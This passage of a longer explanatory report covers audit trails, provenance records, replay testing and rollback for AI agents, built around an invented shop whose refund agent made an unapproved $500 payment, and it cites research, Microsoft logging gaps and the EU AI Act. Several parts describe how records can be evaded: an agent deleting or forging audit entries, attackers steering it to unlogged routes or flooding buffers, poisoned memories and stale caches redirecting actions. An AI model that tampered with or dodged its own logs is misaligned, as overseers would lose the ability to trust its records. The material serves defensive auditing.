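*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a prototype for AI agents. The prototype intercepts each tool call and records the proposed action, the rules used to check it, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also records which sources the agent had read, which software versions were running, and which agent had delegated the task.

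The recorder puts each event into a standard form and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links it to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It then publishes the 32-byte value Rₜ on a public blockchain. The full content of the events stays in a separate encrypted store, and the operator can give an auditor the keys to individual events.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. In the "fork" test, they created a second version of the log at each position that split off from the original there. The table shows how many of the ten attempts each configuration detected.

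| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | Chain, batches and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleted event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordered events | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The chain missed changes to the last event because no later hash depended on it. The Merkle batches caught these changes, but the 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so no events were left in an open batch. In a live system, up to 99 recent events could be in one. The nine detections in the first column suggest that the test edited events without recalculating the later hashes. If an operator did recalculate them, protection would depend on the published roots.

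Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder closes a batch and signs its root after every hundredth event. These results come from simulated work. In five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, the recorder added about 14 microseconds per event.

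Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on Ethereum. At the lower price, the example shop's 120,000 daily records would cost about $2.75 a day. But the shop probably doesn't need a blockchain. The researchers think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. If the parties can agree on an outside auditor in advance, a timestamping service or a shared log may suit them better. A public blockchain is mainly useful in disputes between companies that never agreed on whom to trust.

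The researchers explicitly don't claim that the recorder captures everything. Actions that bypass it leave no trace, nor do events that someone suppresses before their batch closes. Records written after an attacker takes over the machine may also be false. For production use, the researchers recommend a cryptographic signature from the approver, tied to the specific action, which would make approvals harder to forge.

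Shah and Kathrotia point out that the design centres on tool calls and doesn't record compaction or the merging of memories. A company that adopts it would have to add those records.

The recorder's encryption also makes events harder to erase. The recorder derives each event's key from a batch key, so anyone who has the batch key can recreate an event key after it is deleted. To erase one customer's event, the shop would have to protect the other 99 events in the batch another way and then destroy the batch key.

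### Who should hold the trail

The agent must not be able to write to the audit trail. Otherwise it could delete the record of a mistake or add a false approval, either because an attacker told it to or because it was trying to finish its task. The harness should send the records to a program on another machine, using an account that can add records but not change or delete them. As with the permission files, the agent's tools must run under a different account from the harness.

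Separating the accounts doesn't ensure that every record arrives. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker might steer the agent to an unlogged route or flood the harness with events until its buffer overflows, and leave both problems unsolved. The shop can reduce the harm by having the harness pay a refund only after it receives confirmation that the record has arrived. Refunds would then stop whenever the logging system failed, which is inconvenient but safer than paying without a record. The agent could still answer customers' questions.

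People shouldn't control an audit trail that records their own edits, either. Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes the operator won't rewrite the store, so it doesn't protect against one who does. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log that the operator can rewrite to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. The crew may keep it honestly, but investigators trust a flight recorder more because the manufacturer seals it and someone independent of the airline opens it.

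For the refund agent, the support manager and the administrators could have read access to the trail while the security team manages it. The accountant would hold the nightly hashes. Keeping the hashes with someone outside is more important in a company too small for a security team, because the same person may run the agent, its database and its log.

Depositing a copy of the log outside the harness doesn't prevent the harness from omitting events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in agents' logs. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain failed because it protects whatever the harness writes, true or not. If the harness never records a payment, the hashes still match, and so does the deposited copy.

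Misconduct is easier to prove than good conduct. With one authentic record of a $3,000 refund and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it, the shop can show that the agent exceeded its authority. To show that the agent never did so, the shop needs an independent source in which any such refund would have appeared.

The payment company's monthly statement is a source of this kind. Suppose it lists 1,250 refunds in September, and the shop finds matching audit records for 1,247 of them. The coverage is

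1,247 / 1,250 = 99.76%

The shop must take the expected number, 1,250, from the statement. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an expected number taken from the log itself leaves out the missing events. The log would then appear 100% complete. The three unmatched refunds may have an innocent explanation, such as an employee paying them by hand on the payment company's website. If the agent has its own login there, the shop can tell its refunds apart from those made by employees.

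A matching record may still lack the detail an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an action appears in the log and whether its record has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. If the shop's record of a refund contains the order number but no amount, the refund counts towards coverage, but an auditor can't tell whether the agent stayed within its refund limit.

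### Comparing the log with the live store

The payment statement doesn't cover changes to the agent's memory. To test whether the log contains all of those changes, the shop can copy the live memory store at a particular moment, replay the log up to the same moment and compare the result with the copy. Without a common cut-off, entries that the agent saves during the test would look like errors.

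In the invented shop, the replay produces 48,210 entries, but the store contains 48,213. Some changes are therefore missing from the log. The three extra entries could be three unlogged additions, or five unlogged additions and two unlogged deletions. The counts would be equal if someone had only replaced the text of an existing entry. The shop should therefore compare the identifier and hash of every entry:

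| Result of the comparison | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Entry in the store but not in the replay | Unlogged addition |
| Entry in the replay but not in the store | Unlogged deletion |
| Same identifier, different hash | Unlogged edit |

A fault in the replay program could produce the same results, so the shop should investigate each difference before blaming anyone. If one of the extra entries reads "Refunds up to $500 need no approval", the shop should block that entry before investigating.

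This comparison can't find a change that someone reversed before the test. An administrator could raise the refund limit in the memory store at noon and restore it at one o'clock, and a comparison at midnight would find no difference. Hourly tests would catch more of these changes but would still miss any that were reversed between two tests. The database's change log could reveal them, provided the administrator couldn't switch it off.

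Comparing memory also can't show whether the harness recorded every retrieval. A retrieval doesn't change the store, so the replay is still correct even if the record of a retrieval is missing.

### Making known test edits by every route

The shop can test the log more directly by making harmless changes to the agent's state and checking that each one was recorded. It should try every possible route for making such changes, including routes that nobody is supposed to use.

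| Route | Test edit in the invented shop |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the agent | A test customer asks for store credit from now on |
| Memory console | An administrator adds a note about a test order |
| Consolidation job | The job merges two test notes |
| Settings file | A developer lowers the payment limit by $1 and restores it |
| Tool supplier | A test server changes the description of a tool |
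| Direct database access | An administrator rewrites a test note with a database command |

The database edit is the most likely to go unrecorded, since only the database can record it. The shop should also check that switching off the database's logging leaves a record on another machine.

If even one test edit leaves no record, the log is incomplete. If all of them leave records, the shop can estimate how often the logging might still fail. Suppose it makes ten edits by each of the six routes and finds all 60 in the log. If the true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

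*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

So the miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. This bound applies only to the six routes and to changes similar to the test edits. If the payment supplier's support staff can also change a setting, the test doesn't cover those changes.

The bound also applies to the six routes combined, in the proportions the shop tested. For any one route, ten successful edits give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. To lower each route's bound to 5%, the shop would need 59 successful edits per route, or 354 in total. A script can make most of these edits.

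*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the monitoring company Datadog on Microsoft's software for building agents. In August 2025, Datadog created an agent and made changes that should have produced records according to Microsoft's documentation. After 24 hours, allowed in case the log was slow, four types of change were still missing: changes to the agent's authentication, changes to its logging settings, sharing the agent, and publishing a new version.

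Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it. When Datadog tested again in October, all four types appeared in the log. In November, changes to authentication and to logging settings were missing again. Knowles reports that in later tests these records appeared only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

A single test can easily miss an intermittent logging fault. If the log loses 30% of one type of record, one test edit of that type has a 70% chance of missing the fault, while ten edits have about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of all missing it. The shop should repeat its tests on a schedule and after every software update, because a successful test shows only that the logging worked at the time.

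### Files missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records

Records of what an agent reads can be incomplete too. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search and summarise a company's documents, include references to the files it used for a response. In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman disclosed that Copilot had sometimes read a file and reported its contents without the expected reference appearing in the audit log.

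In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman says he came across the fault on July 4 while testing a product for his company, and reported it to Microsoft. On August 2, Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on August 17 and that he could publish his findings on August 18.

Korman describes the audit log as empty in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) gives a narrower account, in which the log contained an event for the conversation but not the name of the file. On that account, a count of Copilot events would have found nothing missing, but a search for everyone who had read a particular file would have missed the access. When Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test after the fix, the record included the files.

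Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" but not "critical". It didn't issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers didn't need to install the Copilot update themselves. Korman writes that Microsoft told him on August 14 it had no plans to inform customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so the flaw had probably existed for at least a year.

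Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a flaw that matters only until the software changes, but repairing the logging doesn't add missing file names to old records. A company that doesn't know about the fault may take a missing name as evidence that nobody opened the file through Copilot. Korman argued that companies with legal duties to track access to sensitive data needed to know this. He also told companies with Copilot licences that their logs were probably wrong, but he gave no figures for how often the fault occurred in ordinary use.

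A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because it would have protected the incomplete records too. A customer could have looked for the fault by having Copilot summarise known test files and then searching the log for their names. But the fault appeared only in some circumstances, so 60 nearly identical tests could all have passed, and the 5% bound would have been misleading. Such tests need to vary as much as employees' real requests.

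## Tracing a corrupted answer to its cause and restoring the agent

On October 1, the finance manager of the invented shop finds a $500 refund in the payment company's September statement. The agent paid it on September 14 without asking anyone, although the shop had lowered the limit to $50 in June. The memory store contains the $50 rule, and the audit trail correctly records the edit. The shop needs to learn why the agent paid anyway, which other refunds broke the limit, and what it has to repair.

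### Preserving the state and rebuilding the context

The shop first copies everything that might change: the memory store and its search index, the settings files, the tool definitions, the transcript of the September 14 session, and a record of the exact model and harness versions. It also pauses the consolidation job, which could rewrite a suspect memory overnight, and the job that deletes session logs after 30 days, which would remove the transcript on October 14. It leaves suspect entries in place for now because the investigator needs them for later tests. Lowering the payment permission to $50 is safe because the audit trail keeps the old value, and it stops further losses whatever the cause turns out to be.

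The investigator then rebuilds the prompt that the model received on September 14. To do this, the investigator uses the audit records to fetch the versions of the memories, tool definitions and instructions that were in that prompt, not the current ones, and checks their hashes.

### From the last good session to the source

For comparison, the investigator looks for the most recent session in which the agent handled a similar request correctly.

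| | Last good session, September 12 | Bad session, September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | $480 for a lost parcel | $500 for a damaged parcel |
| Model, instructions and tool definitions | Same | Same |
| Payment permission | Up to $500 | Up to $500 |
| Memories in the prompt | "Refunds up to $50 need no approval; pass larger ones to a person." | The same entry, and "Damaged parcels: ask for a photo, then refund up to $500 without approval." |
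| Action | Passed the request to a person | Paid $500 |

The extra memory is the obvious possible cause, but the requests also differ, so the agent might simply treat damaged parcels more generously than lost ones.

The investigator next traces the entry's provenance. The consolidation job created it on the night of June 12 from two older entries, the finance manager's $500 rule and a note about asking for photos. On June 15, the administrator replaced the $500 rule, but the merged entry kept its own copy of the amount. The record of that edit includes a failed check, but nobody acted on it, so the payment permission stayed at $500.

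The chain ends with the finance manager, who had the authority to set the rule, so this was not an attack. If it had ended with a customer's message, the shop would also have to look for other entries from that customer.

### How well models find the fault in an ordinary trace

A company without provenance records might give the transcript to a language model and ask where the agent went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) tested this on Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from systems in which several agents work together. The models had to name the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step where the error occurred. The three experts who annotated the failures also found the task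 hard. They spent about 84 hours on it, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

More recent methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first uses a model to identify which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses the decisive error from these candidates. With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the correct agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model identified the exact step in only 17.9% when it was given the whole transcript at once, so most of the improvement comes from the method rather than from a newer model.

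Accuracy still depends heavily on trace length. DeFA found the exact step in 17.2% of traces with 33 to 130 steps. It reached 80.3% on 300 text traces from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark built by inserting errors into runs. *DCFA* (2026), which describes another method, also lists very long traces as a limitation.

A diagnosis can be judged by whether it leads to a repair, as well as by whether it agrees with an annotator's. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests this in a simulated back office that handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A model reads a failed run and replaces one action, and the original agent continues from that point. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. The paper cites research in which always naming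 the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. That shortcut doesn't work on this test, where requiring a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

Even a perfect reading of the September 14 transcript would not fully explain the $500 refund. It could identify the step at which the agent relied on the merged entry, but not the merge itself, which happened in a background job three months earlier. As Shah and Kathrotia point out, DeFA also has to infer links between steps that a harness can record directly. The investigator used the provenance records to trace the payment back to the merge without guessing.

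### Testing the suspected cause by replay

Provenance shows where the entry came from, but not whether it changed the agent's decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about cause requires an experiment. The investigator restores the agent to its state at a point before the failure, changes only the suspected part of its history, and lets it continue.

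The shop does this on a test system with a simulated payment tool. It runs the agent 20 times with the merged entry and 20 times without it, starting each run just before the model call in which the entry first appeared. Every prompt includes the $50 rule, and the simulated permission allows $500, as the real one did in September.

| Prompt | Runs | Paid $500 without approval |
|---|---|---|
| With the merged entry | 20 | 18 |
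| Without the merged entry | 20 | 1 |

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before the tested decision fixed, because a complete rerun may diverge for unrelated reasons. Each run should then continue until the agent pays, refuses or passes the request on. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) reports that a misleading memory can take effect over several steps, so the first action after retrieval may look normal. For instance, the refund agent might look up the order first in every run.

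Repeated runs are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding depends on how the server groups requests. If the shop had run the agent only once with the entry and once without it, the chance of a payment in the first run and none in the second would have been 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. About one such test in seven would have shown no difference or the opposite result.

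With 20 runs of each kind, chance is a very poor explanation. The agent paid in 19 of the 40 runs. If the entry made no difference, the probability that at least 18 of those 19 would fall among the 20 runs with the entry is

[C(20,18) × C(20,1) + C(20,19) × C(20,0)] / C(40,19) ≈ 0.00000003

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The rates themselves are less certain. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 70% to 97% with the entry and from 1% to 24% without it.

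The comparison shows that the entry greatly increased the chance of a wrong payment in this session. It doesn't show that the entry caused every other wrong refund, or that it was the only cause here. The payment also needed a permission that allowed $500. Jaineet Shah notes that when a failure requires two faults together, testing them one at a time can make each look fully responsible. His software can divide the responsibility between them, but he has tested this only on small artificial examples. The shop has little use for this split because it should fix both faults. The agent also made the payment once without the entry, which is another reason to fix the permission.

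A replay is reliable only if the restored state is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 simulated states from snapshots whose hashes matched the originals. Copies of the same state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 matched. The final result was the same in every case, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the mismatch. The experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show how often such a gap would change a model's decision.

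For this reason, the investigator should compare the unedited replay with the original session, not just with other replays. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action and confirm that each tool result is identical before they change anything. In the shop, 18 of the 20 runs with the entry ended in payment, so the test system usually reproduces the failure. If only 2 had, the restored state might have been incomplete, or the original payment might have been a rare event.

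### When the model version is no longer available

If the provider withdraws the September model version before the shop can run its replay, the shop can use the successor, but the replay will then test the successor rather than the September version. Jaineet Shah's software treats a change of model as a separate intervention for the same reason.

If the successor also pays far more often with the merged entry than without it, it is more plausible that the entry misled the earlier model. If the successor never pays, the shop learns little about what happened in September, because the newer model may just be better at handling contradictory rules. The incident report should then state that the entry was in the prompt and the payment was consistent with it, but that nobody could test whether the entry caused the payment. The shop can still remove the entry because it contradicts the policy.

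A company can reduce this risk by running the replay soon after an incident and saving every output. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can also keep the weights. Jaineet Shah found that a local model repeated its runs exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

### Finding the other affected sessions

According to the retrieval records, 412 sessions have received the merged entry since June 15, and the agent paid refunds in 37 of them. Some of those refunds may have been under $50 or approved by an employee, so the shop checks each one against the limit and its list of approvals. It doesn't need to replay the sessions for this, because whether a refund broke the policy doesn't depend on why the agent paid it.

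The other 375 sessions could also have done damage. In them, the agent may have promised a refund that an employee later paid by hand, or saved its decision as a new memory. The investigator therefore follows provenance forwards from the merged entry to the memories derived from it, searches for sessions that retrieved those, and repeats the process until no new memories turn up. The audit records go back to June, but the shop has deleted the transcripts from before September, so it may learn of promises made in those conversations only when customers complain.

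Searching by entry would miss wrong refunds that had another cause, like the one payment in the replay without the entry, so the shop should also check every refund above $50 in the payment company's statements since June 15.

### What remains after a database is restored

Restoring an old copy of the memory database may not fully repair the agent. The old copy may already contain memories derived from the bad entry, and copies of the entry may exist outside the database. A search index can keep returning text that is no longer in the database. The prompt of an open conversation may include a summary that mentions the $500 limit, and another agent may have saved the rule in its own memory.

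Restoring the database doesn't recover money either. Ding and colleagues argue that effects outside the agent, such as a purchase, must remain traceable to the stored state that authorised them. If the shop returned all its records to their state before September 14, the agent would have no record of paying the $500 and could pay it again. An approval that someone had already used could also look unused. The shop must therefore exclude its payment and approval records from any rollback. The finance manager decides whether to ask customers for money back, and the shop links each decision to the original payment.

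A rollback can also miss state on the server that runs the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, a language model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, and uses them to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The server can keep these numbers in a key/value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every reply.

In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when an application deletes a rejected part of a conversation but continues with the old cache. Their simulated agent had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient, and the rejected part named an attacker instead. Across seven open-weight models, the agent chose the attacker in 25 of 63 cases, although the attacker's name no longer appeared in the text sent to the model. When they rebuilt the cache from the approved conversation, the agent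 chose the attacker in none of the 63.

Two models chose the attacker in all nine of their cases, while three never did. On five of the models, telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the attacker's successes from 25 to 14 of 45 cases. When Zhang and Yang instead used the rollback function of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, the attacker still succeeded in 25 of 45 cases on the same five models. LangGraph had correctly removed the rejected text from the conversation, but it doesn't control the model server's cache.

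The problem arises only if the application keeps using a session's old cache. The server programs vLLM and SGLang are not affected, because they reuse cached results only for text in the new request. Zhang and Yang classify the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. If the company controls the server, it can rebuild the session's cache, cut it back to the last approved point, or load a copy saved at that point. All three methods worked in every case the researchers tested. They estimate that rebuilding one session's cache on a shared server takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds to clear and rebuild the caches of all 64 customers. If a provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia advise recording that fact and resending the approved conversation without relying on stored server state.

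### Version control with ChronoMem

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes version control for the memory of agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. The software saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. A rollback loads an earlier snapshot, and the agent can then read only that version. ChronoMem then removes all later versions from its history, so an investigator should copy them beforehand. It updates the search index only after restoring the memory, and that update isn't guaranteed to succeed. A rollback doesn't reverse payments or other effects outside the memory.

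Users can also describe the version they want in ordinary language, for example by asking to undo the change about a certain trip. This is not reliable enough for a refund policy. ChronoMem selected the exact version for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the paper gives 33.4% in its results table and 39.4% in its text. The shop should select a version by its identifier, after a person has read its contents.

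Su and colleagues also tested whether an agent could answer questions as if it had never seen the later information. They scored each answer from 0 to 100% by its overlap with the correct one. The ranges in the table cover three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Score on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Instruction to go back, with memory unchanged | 0.9–2.8% |
| Full history, with an instruction to ignore later events | 13.5–20.6% |
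| Relevant memories retrieved, without a rollback | 19.4–28.9% |
| ChronoMem rollback | 31.3–38.5% |

The rollback scores are still low, probably in part because ChronoMem often restored the wrong version. Larger models might follow the instructions better. Even so, the results suggest that removing unwanted information from what the agent can read works better than asking the agent to ignore it.

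### When to roll back and when to correct an entry

| | Roll back the whole memory | Correct a single entry |
|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Many bad entries from a known period, or an attacker who had access to the store | One known entry whose derived copies the shop can trace |
| What the shop loses | Every legitimate change since the snapshot | Confidence that it has found every copy |
| Main danger | Old policies and erased personal data return | An unrecorded copy continues to mislead the agent |

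A rollback is the better choice when the shop can't tell good entries from bad ones. Suppose an attacker could write to the memory store for two days. Rolling back would lose two days of customer preferences, but it would be less work than checking every entry, and safer if the attacker could also have falsified the provenance. The longer the problem goes unnoticed, the more legitimate changes a rollback discards.

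The shop can recover some of them by restoring the snapshot to a separate copy and adding back changes it has checked, such as approved policy edits. It must also repeat any deletions that customers requested after the snapshot, or their personal data will return to the agent's memory.

No rollback would work for the $500 refund. The $500 rule was still official before June 15, so restoring a version from before then would undo the finance manager's decision. Every version since then contains the merged entry. The shop revokes that entry and the memories derived from it, then writes a new entry that contains only the instruction to ask for a photo of damaged parcels. It then rebuilds the search index and closes any open conversation whose prompt contains the old text. The agent starts new sessions with fresh caches for the customers in those conversations.

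To verify the repair, the shop searches the memory with differently worded questions about refunds and confirms that no revoked entry appears. It checks that the permission allows a $40 refund and blocks a $500 one. It also replays the September 14 request, along with several variations of it, using the repaired memory, and counts how often the agent attempts a wrong payment. If there are none in 60 runs, the true rate could still be almost 5%, as with the 60 test edits to the log, but the new permission would block those payments.

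The shop can then restart the consolidation job, but it should inspect the job's output the next morning. If an old session note still mentions the $500 limit, the job could create the same entry again.

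## Judging a product against laws, standards and its own logs

The invented shop could trace its $500 refund because it had designed its own records. A company that buys a finished agent product depends on whatever the vendor chose to record. The law doesn't yet settle what vendors should record, so the buyer has to read the vendor's documentation closely and then test the logs.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

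The EU AI Act's explicit logging rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
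| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |
| 25(4) | Provider and its suppliers of models, tools and services | Agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |

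Nobody has to comply with these four articles yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). Under it, the articles apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

The Act will apply to systems already in use by the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterward. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. Editing one memory is unlikely to count as a significant design change, but giving an agent a tool that lets it reject job applicants by itself might. A dated record of the tool list would help show whether the agent got the tool before or after the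 starting date.

The six-month minimum in the European Commission's *Article 26* covers only logs that the deployer controls. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor may hold most of the logs, and as the provider it must keep those. A tool supplier may hold other logs that neither the deployer nor the vendor can see. Article 25(4) gives the provider a basis for demanding access to these logs, and perhaps advance notice of changes to tool definitions, but it exempts tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence.

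The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list refunds. The shop's duties today come from other laws, such as the data-protection rules on erasure, and from its contracts.

### Whether a changed memory or tool list is an event to log

Article 12 doesn't mention memories or tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which reproduces the law, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

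- identifying situations that may create a risk or lead to a "substantial modification" of the system
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the definition of a substantial modification alongside the rule. A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment of the system, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

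Suppose the invented shop also runs an agent that screens job applications, which would normally be high-risk. Three changes to its state would fare differently under this wording:

1. A recruiter asks for shorter summaries, and the agent saves the preference. This has little bearing on any of the three purposes.
2. A consolidation job turns several old notes into the rule "Reject applicants with more than a year out of work." The rule could discriminate against parents and people who have been ill, so the change is relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring. It doesn't have to be a substantial modification to count.
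3. A supplier adds a `send_rejection` tool, and the agent starts turning people down without a recruiter's involvement. If the provider assessed the agent as an assistant to recruiters, this could well be a substantial modification, because human oversight is one of the high-risk requirements.

The wording therefore covers some changes to agent state, depending on what they could lead to. A provider could argue for a narrower reading, in which a log of inputs, outputs and errors is enough because it shows that the agent has started rejecting more people. Article 12 doesn't settle the question, but the broader reading seems better, because such a log might not show why rejections rose, and a deployer that can't find the cause would struggle to monitor the agent properly.

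Even on the broader reading, Article 12 doesn't specify what each record must contain. The only detailed list applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a dated entry reading "memory updated" might satisfy the law, although it would be almost useless to an investigator.

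Engineers and researchers have begun to suggest what Article 12 logging should cover, but their suggestions have no legal authority. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* links Article 12 to logs of a model's use, records of training experiments, and versions of training and reference data. An agent's memory store might count as reference data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

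### Standards and risk lists

Vendors also cite standards and industry guidance, most of which bind nobody directly. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems and, like other ISO standards, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes AI guidance that private companies may ignore. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists major risks for agents, including poisoned memory and compromised suppliers. The list can help a buyer decide what to test, but it isn't a certification scheme.

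European standards can have more legal weight. If the Commission cites a standard for the AI Act in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The provider may still comply another way.

A buyer can make any of these documents binding by writing it into the contract. The contract should name the version and the exact clauses, since a phrase like "aligned with NIST" commits the vendor to very little.

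### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents. Sharif published the current version in August as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and an individual submission carries no IETF endorsement. The "Standards Track" label on the first page is the status the author hopes the draft will achieve. The draft expires on February 19, 2027, and under its own terms others should cite it only as "work in progress".

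Every record has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent, its version, the session, the action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. The most useful field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Under the draft, a payment by a high-risk system must have a record of the decision to allow it, written before the payment, and should have a second record of the result. A log written only afterwards can't prove that a check happened before the money left. Software could still mislabel a late record, so an auditor should compare the record's timestamp with the payment company's.

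The format is less suited to auditing changes of state. It has seven types of action:

- tool call
- tool response
- decision
- delegation
- escalation
- error
- lifecycle event

No event type is specifically for writing or retrieving a memory. A configuration change counts as a lifecycle event, but the fields for the old and new state are optional, and there is no dedicated field for the person who made the change. The first record of a session should list the enabled tools and include a hash of the configuration. If a supplier deleted "Look up the order first" from the description of `issue_refund`, the list of tool names would stay the same, and the hash would change only if it covered the description.

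The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records. For a refund, the trail would contain a hash of the tool's arguments, and an auditor would need a separate store to read the amount. This protects customers' privacy, but a buyer has to check that the separate store exists and that the vendor keeps it for as long as the trail.

Each session has its own hash chain that starts from an empty value, so deleting a whole session leaves the other sessions' chains intact. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system, which would expose the deletion if someone compared the stored hashes with the log.

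The draft's account of the AI Act contains several errors. It dates the high-risk logging rules to August 2026, although the Omnibus had already postponed them. It attributes a six-month retention period and a duty to follow recognised standards to Article 12, which contains neither. Its compliance checklist also applies the special list for biometric identification to every high-risk system. Completing this checklist does not show that a product complies with the Act.

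### What three products document

The table compares one memory feature and two agent products. Google's memory revisions are a feature of Memory Bank, a service that stores memories for agents. Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for investigating faults in computer systems. Solace Agent Mesh is software for connecting agents to one another and to a company's data. "Not documented" means that the vendor's guide to the audit log doesn't mention the item, but the product may still record it elsewhere.

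| Question | Google memory revisions | Azure SRE Agent | Solace Agent Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it log memory edits with old and new values? | Yes, as successive versions | Not documented | Not documented |
| Does it log retrievals? | Outside the feature's scope | Not documented | Not documented |
| Does it log tool calls? | Outside the feature's scope | Yes, with inputs and outputs | Yes, without arguments |
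| Does it log changes to tool definitions? | Outside the feature's scope | Not documented | Not documented |
| Does it log permission changes? | Outside the feature's scope | Changes to the agent's Azure resource and identity, in a separate log | Changes to shared resources; otherwise not documented |
| Who can read the log? | In the console, users with a specific permission | Users with the right Azure role | Decided by the customer's log store |
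| Who can delete it? | Deleting a memory also ends access to its history, after up to 48 hours | Not documented | Decided by the customer's log store |
| How long does it last? | Until each revision's expiry time | Not documented | Decided by the customer's log store |

Google's feature covers what the other two guides leave open. The service saves an unchangeable snapshot each time someone creates, updates or deletes a memory, according to *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, a post on Google's developer forum from when the feature was in preview. An investigator can read the sequence of versions, and an administrator can restore an earlier one.

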